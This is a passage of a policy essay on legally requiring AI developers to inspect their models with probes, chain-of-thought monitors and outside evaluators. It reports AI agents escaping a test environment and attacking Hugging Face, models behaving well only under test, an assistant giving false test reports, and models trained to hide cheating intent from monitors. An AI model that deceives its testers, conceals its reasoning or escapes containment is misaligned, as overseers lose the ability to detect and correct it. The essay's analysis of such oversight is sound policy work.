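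They also compare AI models with surgeons. A medical board licenses a surgeon without knowing how her brain produces each decision. It relies on training, examinations and supervised practice, and on the power to revoke her licence if her patients do badly. They conclude that demanding an explanation of an AI model's internal workings before anyone may use it applies a different standard from the one society applies to human experts.

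Instead of an open box, Konrad and colleagues propose Verification Coverage, a report on six features of a particular deployment.

| Component | Evidence a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | The share of real queries that fall within the declared use |
| Verifier strength | A check on each output, and data on how well the check works as models become more capable |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release |
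| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the deployment |
| Contestability | A way for affected people to appeal, with measured response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Conditions for withdrawing the system, set in advance, and a named person to decide |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

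VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A triage system with everything except a monitoring plan would average 0.83 but score 0 overall, and the hospital could not use it until it had one. A 2024 review found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States (9%) contained a prospective study of how the device performs after release. The other 630 would presumably fail the rule on monitoring alone.

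### A model that behaves well only in tests

Much of Konrad and colleagues' argument is compatible with a duty to inspect. They object to letting internal evidence decide whether a model may be used, but a duty can require a company to inspect the model and still base that decision on all the evidence. However, their proposal has a gap when a model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies its situation as a test.

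Suppose Halden has a new model that is either sound or has learned to behave well only in tests, and that the second possibility has a probability of 1%. If both kinds of model would pass every test, a perfect record leaves the probability at 1%. Now suppose Halden runs a mediocre probe, which flags 60% of the deceptive models and 10% of the sound ones. After an alarm the probability is

(0.60 × 0.01) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 5.7%

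After a clean result it is about 0.4%. Neither number is conclusive, but the probe gave Halden evidence that another thousand tests could not.

Such a model could score 1 on all six components of Verification Coverage. Halden could have a named manager, an appeals process, a monitoring plan and clear conditions for withdrawal, and still learn of the problem only after the model had misbehaved in real use. That may be tolerable for a system that drafts letters, but much less so for an agent that can attack other companies' computers. The attack on Hugging Face took place during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a rule that applied only once a model was deployed in hospitals or banks would have come too late.

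The comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks. Medical boards have no test that could reveal an intention to harm patients, so their current practice is a poor guide to what they should do if they had one. Regulators sometimes do require a useful internal test where one exists. An American airline captain over 40 must have an electrocardiogram every year, however well she flies. The result is not enough to license her, and doctors can interpret it without fully understanding the heart. A board judging a surgeon can also draw on long experience of other people. In addition, a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy.

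Konrad and colleagues concede much of this. They say inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive aims inside a model, and is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They still object that understanding a model does not give a company control over it, citing the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported in a medical model. The failed repairs in that study are a reason to doubt that editing a model works, but a company can instead respond to a finding by withholding the model or restricting its use.

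The 60% and 10% in the example are invented, which is a more serious problem. Nobody has measured how well a probe detects a model that learned by itself to behave well in tests, and a probe that flagged both kinds of model equally often would not help distinguish them. Chain-of-thought monitoring has better evidence, since monitors in OpenAI's experiments did significantly better with access to the reasoning than with actions and answers alone. The second premise is therefore sound for agents that plan their misconduct in writing, but mostly unsupported for models that conceal it in their activations.

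### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Probes cost almost nothing to run, and even the most expensive inspection so far looks affordable for a large developer. METR's investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislation, would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For a developer earning $500 million a year, METR's inspection would cost about 0.08% of revenue.

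Lawfare reported in January 2026 that startups dispute that revenue-based exemptions free them from the burden of complying. A large customer might, for example, demand the same evidence from an exempt supplier. False alarms add to the cost for everyone, since delaying a release by two weeks could cost more than the inspection itself.

Trade secrets mainly make it harder to let outsiders check an inspection, since a company can inspect its own model without revealing anything. Anthropic proposes a duty of confidentiality for outside evaluators, and would let developers remove trade secrets from published reports if they say what kind of information they removed. Giving outsiders access may be harder in practice. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies that promised outside evaluators the same access as employees have not fully delivered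 it, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

Monitoring live traffic also raises a privacy problem, because a model's chain of thought often repeats what the user typed. A company can reduce this problem by inspecting the model on test prompts, or by having an automated monitor score conversations and show staff only those it flags. But if a fault appears only in real use, test prompts may miss it, and staff will have to read some customers' conversations.

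### Why companies might not look

A company that inspects its model pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. A $5 million inspection that prevents $6 million of expected harm is worth doing overall, but if the company would have to pay for only half of that harm, inspecting saves it just $3 million, so it has no financial reason to inspect. Competition makes this worse, since the company might also lose customers to a rival if the inspection causes a delay.

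Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He also admits that, although Anthropic voluntarily publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Two months later he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

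Amodei also gives the best argument on the other side. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Interpretability may also spread for commercial reasons. In 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic would try to use it to win business in industries that value explanations, and he urged competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. OpenAI already monitors its models' reasoning voluntarily.

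This works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can admire a published paper on probes, but is unlikely to know whether the company ran a probe on its latest model or where it set the threshold. The business a company can gain by explaining loan decisions to banks also gives it little reason to search for deception that no customer has noticed.

Direct evidence on the fourth premise is scarce, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they leave a working tool unused. The companies' requests for regulation are some indirect evidence. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), the same month that Anthropic published its framework. If voluntary effort were enough, neither company would need rules for its competitors. However, both might also hope to shape rules that they expect anyway.

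### Whether it is too early

Amodei argued in April 2025 that governments should not oblige companies to inspect their models with interpretability tools, "at least at this stage". He thought the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

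In the same essay he set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast for the whole field was more cautious. He would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the tools could come years too late.

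His view of regulation has changed a good deal since then. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it was supporting a disclosure law, though it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called for a mixture of voluntary action and government rules that should be as surgical as possible. By June he had gone further. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency, and took aviation as his model. An outside body would have to test the most powerful models for dangers in four areas:

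- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could accelerate the other dangers

The government could block a model that failed.

None of these proposals raises the question of mandatory interpretability again. Anthropic's framework does not mention it among developers' obligations. The framework would give outside evaluators the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions, but it does not specify activations or chains of thought. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to employees', and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Evaluators with that much access could look at a model's reasoning if they chose to. Amodei also wants AI companies to slow down, partly so that interpretability has time to catch up, according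 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In November Amodei named five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace overall. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, but he did not make inspection a separate principle. He and Anthropic have therefore moved from advocating disclosure to advocating mandatory testing, but he has not publicly withdrawn his objection to an interpretability mandate.

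That objection still applies to circuits, where competent analysts can reach contradictory conclusions about the same small model. But a law could already require the developer of an AI agent to monitor its chain of thought and report the monitor's error rates, and a company would know how to comply. Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams, so a mandate would probably burden its rivals more. It has not proposed one, perhaps because its own researchers think the tools are not ready, or because it doesn't want a legislature choosing its methods.

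### Tools that companies would rather not own

The fifth premise is open to doubt because a duty could change what companies build, record and train for. Companies generally do more of what the law requires, but a duty might still leave regulators with less useful information than before, in four ways.

If the duty applies only to companies that have a tool, some may decide not to build one. Suppose a deception probe would cost Halden $2 million to develop and be worth $3 million to it. Halden would build the probe. But if owning it also meant spending $1.5 million on legal obligations, Halden would lose $500,000 by building it and would do better to go without one, as its rival has.

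The simplest remedy is to apply the duty to every developer above a certain size, whether or not it already has the tool. Halden would then gain nothing by not having it. But lawmakers would need to know that the tool is worth having, and they do not know this about deception probes. Governments could instead pay for development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes and tax credits. It also suggests that federal agencies favour more interpretable systems by counting a lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids. It acknowledges that this preference would require some way to rank companies' efforts, that disclosure may not provide one, and that it might be too early for standard measures of interpretability.

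Nobody has studied whether AI developers would avoid tools in this way. The effect is probably small for a tool with other uses. Google DeepMind built probes to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and would have wanted them with or without a duty. Developers could more easily give up a probe that only reveals embarrassing faults.

### Findings that end up in court

A company may also inspect its models less because what it finds could harm the company. American patent law has similarly discouraged companies from reading patents. Courts can triple the damages for wilful infringement, and Mark Lemley reports in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that companies and their lawyers tell engineers not to read patents, in case that knowledge later counts against them.

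California's SB 53 already creates a similar incentive, because a developer that never looks for deception may have none to report. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, likewise counts a model's deception of its developer as a "critical safety incident", under conditions much like California's. Anthropic's framework defines the term similarly and would give the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

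A duty to inspect partly answers this objection, because having no records would itself be a breach. But the company could still inspect poorly by setting a high threshold or testing only easy cases. The usual proposal is to protect companies that inspect properly and disclose what they find, as American aviation rules do for flight data.

Environmental law offers the best evidence. Many American states have passed audit privilege laws, which keep a company's internal environmental audits out of court. Some also grant immunity from penalties for violations that companies report. The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed privilege and chose a narrower approach. Under a policy from 1995, revised in 2000, it waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover any money the company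 saved by breaking the rule.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this federal policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). They found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, and if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

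These results support combining protection with enforcement, and they support immunity more directly than privilege. They are observational, so the companies that came forward may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Environmental inspectors can also sample a river themselves, whereas AI regulators usually have no independent way to find out what a company overlooked.

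A company could be protected from a regulator's fines but still face lawsuits by injured people. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should give no immunity under state law, and Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A rule modelled on the environmental policy would be consistent with both positions, but companies would still have some reason to fear their own findings.

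### Clean results that mean nothing

A company that needs clean inspection results has a reason to train its models to produce them. A model can learn to do so by behaving better or by revealing less, and inspectors cannot tell from the results which has happened.

OpenAI researchers observed the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They penalised a model in training when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about its intention, which made the monitor much less useful.

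A company could weaken an inspection without any such training, simply by trying repeatedly. Suppose a probe catches 80% of flawed models. If a developer makes ten flawed versions of a model, and the probe's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The developer could then release that version with a clean result and without having lied to anybody.

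The obvious remedy is to keep inspection separate from training. A law could require the developer to keep at least one monitor out of all training, to record what its training rewarded, and to report every version it inspected along with the one it released. An outside evaluator could add a check that the developer had never seen. However, these rules would stop a developer from using some of its best detectors to improve its models, and they would be hard to enforce without access to training records. No published trial has shown how well this separation works in a commercial company.

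### A form to fill in

A duty can also produce paperwork in place of inspection. Amodei has seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He writes that when the company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, a very likely outcome is that requirements that matter little take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A legislature cannot correct such a list as quickly as a company can.

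thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping another of its own, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. Having two documents does not prove that the legal one is empty. It does show how easily legal compliance can become separate from the work it is meant to describe.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have been covered by the law, but employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them, so the researchers could not tell which were breaking it.

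Better incentives can make auditors more truthful. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The new arrangement made their reports much more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

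Anthropic suggests two of the same measures, pooled funding and random assignment, to stop AI developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney again, because a second AI auditor using the same probe might only repeat the first one's mistake. Planting flaws in a model would make it possible to test auditors against a known answer.

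Even with good auditors, a legislature may pass only a weak duty. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills on advanced AI have won little support, while modest ones that match existing industry practice have become law. A duty to inspect that followed this pattern would require OpenAI to keep monitoring its models much as it does now. That would matter if the company later wanted to stop, but it would add little inspection at first.

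### Which premises hold up

The first premise is well supported, because behavioural tests have missed real faults and models can often recognise a test. The third premise is well supported for large developers using probes or chain-of-thought monitors, but less so for circuit tracing or for small companies.

The second premise has good support when agents write out their plans, but much weaker support when the only evidence is in a model's activations, which is where inspection is most attractive in theory. The fourth premise is plausible, and the head of a leading AI company largely accepts it, but the evidence for it comes more from incentives and admissions than from any record of what companies do with their tools.

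The fifth premise is the weakest. Evidence from pollution control suggests that protection for honest disclosure and independent auditors can make a duty more effective, but in both cases somebody could measure the pollution. Nobody has tested either remedy on AI developers, and there is no proven remedy for models that learn to pass inspections. A law that only ordered companies to inspect their models could easily lead them to write more reports without learning more about those models.

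## Forms a duty could take

How much people learn from a duty to inspect depends partly on what it requires. Lawmakers could choose from at least six designs, listed here roughly from least to most demanding. They could require a company to disclose its inspections, use its interpretability tools or explain why not, use validated tools on its most capable models, justify a model's safety with any adequate evidence, open its models to outside evaluators, or keep its models inspectable.

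### Disclose what was inspected

The most detailed proposal for disclosure concerns the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report five indicators regularly, for example with each new model. The version that Davies and Guest presented in July, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, listed four and treated outside access separately. Those four are:

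- naturalness, or how easily a person can follow the chain of thought, which a language model checked against human ratings scores from 0 to 4
- faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the computation the model actually performed
- detection, reported as the share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitor
- uplift, or how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone

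Faithfulness can fail in several ways, so it needs several tests. A model may reach an answer first and justify it afterwards, which testers can expose by planting a hint, as in OpenAI's example of the professor's note. A model may need to write text to compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation, so testers alter the text and check whether the answer gets worse. The wording may also carry hidden information, so testers paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops.

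Under the fifth indicator, access, qualified outsiders would get the raw chain of thought and enough detail about the model's architecture to judge whether the model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Davies and Bearman would not make the raw text public, because rivals could use it to train their own models.

Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported uplift and only partly reported the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible, since at least one company has reported each indicator. That is a generous reading, because no company has fully reported any indicator except uplift. The companies also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so nobody can use their figures to rank them.

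Disclosure takes little extra work, because developers already run many of these tests and publish system cards. But they can comply without disclosing much that is informative. The proposal lets developers choose the tests, partly so that they can't tune a model to a fixed benchmark, but this also lets them choose tests that make their models look good. They can also report a problem and carry on. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman accept as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

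Their indicators also leave out probes and circuits. The disclosure rule that Amodei favoured in 2025 would have covered these. It would need to make companies state, for each tool, whether they ran it, what they ran it on, and what its error rates were.

### Use available tools or explain why not

Under Britain's corporate governance code, a listed company follows each provision or explains publicly why it has not. This approach seems to have no organised backers in AI policy, though the EU's Code of Practice is similar in that signatories must be able to justify the methods they choose.

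The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for requiring organisations to inspect their models' reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. The company apparently had a suitable tool but was not using it on those agents.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. When OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according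 to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A replay is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI knew what it was looking for. The system's performance in September is better evidence. When a model in training found a way onto the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

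The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. If Halden spends $10 million a year running its coding assistant, monitoring all of its use would cost another $2 million a year.

A company could evade the rule by giving the same stock explanation every year, such as "The tool is not sufficiently validated", which would be true of almost every interpretability tool today. A regulator could limit this by accepting that explanation only from companies that also report what they are doing to validate the tool.

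### Use validated tools above a threshold

Under this design, a tool would have to pass a blind trial, as reactor inspectors do, and developers would then have to run it on every model above some level of capability. The nearest proposal comes from OpenAI. On 1 December 2026 the Greek outlet InfoCom reported, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, that OpenAI's leaders want shared capability limits, which a company could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The criteria for exceeding the first limit would focus on monitorability, or how well people can monitor a model, whereas the design described here would also test the monitoring tool. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

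OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable by teaching it to reason at length, without moving it past a limit based on perplexity alone. The EU's threshold, which is based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, is cruder but easier to check.

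Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could run the trials, though it would be judging its founders' tools. The trials would be expensive, since each kind of flaw needs dozens of specially trained models.

The rule could also discourage companies from submitting their tools, because nobody would have to run one until a tool had passed. Lawmakers could reverse that incentive by barring models above the threshold until a validated tool existed, but this would amount to a ban of unknown length.

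### Justify safety with any adequate evidence

A duty could require developers to make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers would have to show that their system is safe, but could choose the method. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

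Halden could base its argument on probe results, behavioural tests, or restrictions that keep its assistant away from anything it could damage. Inspection becomes necessary only if the argument fails without it. An argument that depends on strict containment might need no interpretability at all, but one that depends on the claim "this model does not deceive its testers" would be weak if it rested only on the model's answers to those testers. This condition largely avoids Konrad and colleagues' objection that internal evidence should not decide everything.

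In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (reward-based training) continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Several of OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier models protect the evidence an inspector would need. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward a model for making it look good, and developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Other guidelines provide ways to stop a training run. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto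 the run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to each new stage, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says its requirements slow its releases, which is the main drawback.

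The September guidelines have two large gaps as a model for law. They cover training but not deployment, and every manager with a veto works for the company. A developer that writes its own safety case can also choose evidence that suits it. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings. A long safety case based on such results could look thorough but omit the situation that matters, so a duty that relies on safety cases needs a regulator able to notice what is missing.

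### Let outside evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI, at least, has since given narrower access than it promised.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

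thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings.

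thezvi thinks the organisations well chosen and the work useful, but denies that this is employee-level access. The projects are short, evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The other dispute is over what evaluators may publish. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators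 it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a law on access would need to protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions.

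A legal duty could improve on these arrangements by letting a regulator set the scope and choose the evaluator. It would still have to specify access to activations and chains of thought, because an evaluator given only office access and summaries might have "access" without being able to inspect the model's reasoning. Only a handful of organisations can do such work, and Apollo's project alone takes 24 person-months, not counting the time of the OpenAI researchers who help.

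### Keep models inspectable

The other five designs are much less useful if the model stops writing down its reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that press reports suggested GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, although OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down.

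Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. For example, if Halden sent activations through a 60-layer network four times, the depth would rise from about 60 layers to about 240. Redwood Research wants companies to report the figure for all models near the frontier, including prototypes used only internally, and to have outsiders verify it. The outsiders could do this without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability for regular outside review, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they trade it off against performance.

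A duty to report and explain would leave a company free to choose a design whose reasoning is less readable. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers document such a choice in the system card, and that they consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its chain of thought becomes harder to monitor during training.

Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that leading AI companies founded, recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability can provide similar insight. It also advises against training chains of thought to "look nice". Both recommendations apply only "all else equal", so they don't cover cases where the less readable model is cheaper or more capable, which are the only cases where a developer has to choose between the two.

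Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind propose something closer to an obligation. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, developers would have to show that any move away from chain-of-thought reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor, and regulation might protect transparent architectures.

How much compulsion this needs depends on the monitorability tax, which *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, defines as the cost to a developer of staying monitorable compared with the benefit to society. Suppose readable reasoning costs Halden an extra $30 million a year and brings $100 million of benefit, of which Halden receives $10 million. Halden would lose $20 million a year, even though society as a whole would gain. If the cost were $5 million, Halden would keep its model readable without being told to. The paper recommends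 that governments build the means of verification now, before anyone knows how large the tax will be.

There is a serious case against a law that would protect today's chains of thought unconditionally. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that supervising a model's reasoning directly could make the model much safer, even if the reasoning became somewhat less readable, and such a law would forbid that trade. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, and that measuring monitorability and using the results were the two ideas without significant drawbacks.

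Developers could also satisfy a strict rule in form only, because a model could keep writing long, readable chains of thought while doing the important reasoning in its activations. Public disclosure might make this worse, because a developer that expects customers and journalists to read the reasoning has a motive to clean it up. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure for this reason, which is also a reason to show the raw text to evaluators instead.

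### An alarm a week before release

Suppose Halden has learned from its assistant's false test reports and now runs its deception probe before every release. In trials, the probe caught 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. Halden also has a circuit-tracing tool that nobody has validated, and its assistant reasons in readable text.

On Monday, a week before a new version is due, the probe raises an alarm. If 2% of such models are deceptive, the alarm raises the probability that this one is deceptive to about 25%. The assistant's chains of thought contain nothing suspicious. The circuit tool's output suggests that the probe only reacted to harmless discussion of failed tests, which is the explanation Halden's managers would prefer.

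| Design | Record | Investigate | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | The probe run and its result | Not required | In the system card | No |
| Use or explain | Tools used, and reasons for omitting any | Only if "use" includes following up | To the regulator, on request | No |
| Validated tools | The score, threshold and follow-up | Yes, with a different test | To the regulator | Until the follow-up is complete |
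| Safety case | The alarm and Halden's answer to it | As far as the argument needs | To the reviewers | Until they accept the case |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever evaluators need to see | Evaluators may do so | Evaluators publish, with redactions | Only if the law gives them that power |
| Keep inspectable | Architecture and training choices | Not required | Changes in monitorability | No |

A disclosure rule lets Halden release its model on schedule as long as it mentions the alarm. If the rule covered only chain-of-thought indicators, Halden could publish good scores on those and leave out the probe.

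Halden can satisfy a use-or-explain rule almost at once. It has run the probe and read the chains of thought, and it can truthfully explain that it does not rely on the circuit tool because nobody has validated it. After giving that explanation, it can't fairly use the same tool to dismiss the alarm. The rule should include this restriction, since otherwise companies would call unproven tools unreliable when the results were bad and informative when they were good.

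If the assistant is above the capability threshold, a validated-tool rule gives the alarm legal force. Halden's best second test would be to compare what the assistant reported in 3,000 internal sessions with an independent log of the tests it ran, which its engineers could do without interpretability tools. If they find false reports, they have confirmed the fault and can postpone the release. If they find none, the rate of false reports in sessions like these is probably below 0.1%, although the assistant might behave differently with customers or deceive them about something else.

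A safety case gives Halden another option. Halden could show customers the log beside every report, so that they would see a false claim immediately. Reviewers might accept this for test results but reasonably object that the probe doesn't identify what the assistant is being deceptive about. Halden would then have to restrict the assistant further or hold it back. A company can abandon a planned release over evidence of this kind, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception, including about which actions it had taken.

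Outside evaluators would have no stake in the circuit tool's convenient answer, which may be their greatest value here. But if their six-week project had ended the month before the alarm, they might never hear of it. Even if they did, Halden could release the assistant before they published. A rule requiring organisations to tell evaluators about every alarm before release would solve part of this problem.

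The duty to keep models inspectable is why there are readable chains of thought to check, but it doesn't specify what Halden should do about the alarm. If the duty also restricts training against monitors, Halden can't use the most tempting fix, training the assistant until the probe stops reacting.

The hardest question for any of these designs is what happens if the week runs out before Halden knows the answer. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI's teams suspect a breach of a critical security boundary in training or testing, the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Halden could apply the same burden of proof to a release. Suppose two more weeks of tests would cost $1 million and would settle whether the assistant is deceptive, while releasing a deceptive assistant would cost customers $10 million. At a 25%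 chance of deception, the expected loss from releasing is $2.5 million, so waiting is worth the $1 million. The case for waiting would be much weaker if the tests were unlikely to settle the question.

### A small firm and an open-weight release

Now suppose Halden has 12 employees and adapts a model that another company built. Complying with a disclosure rule would take it perhaps a few days. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not at the forefront, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations, and a law could do the same. A capability threshold would probably exempt Halden from the validated-tool rule. Halden's safety case could be short if the assistant had few dangerous abilities and little access to customers' systems.

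Outside evaluation would be harder to arrange, because the few qualified organisations would presumably work on the most capable models first. A duty to keep models inspectable would fall mostly on Halden's supplier, because Halden would not have chosen the architecture. But Halden's own further training could make the chain of thought less readable, so the duty would have to cover that too. None of these exemptions is a good reason to ignore the alarm, since even a firm of 12 could compare the assistant's reports with a log.

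If Halden plans to publish the weights, the release will provide much of what an access rule would require. Anyone with the hardware could run probes, read the model's reasoning and test the alarm. They still couldn't see the training data, earlier versions of the model or the records of how Halden trained it.

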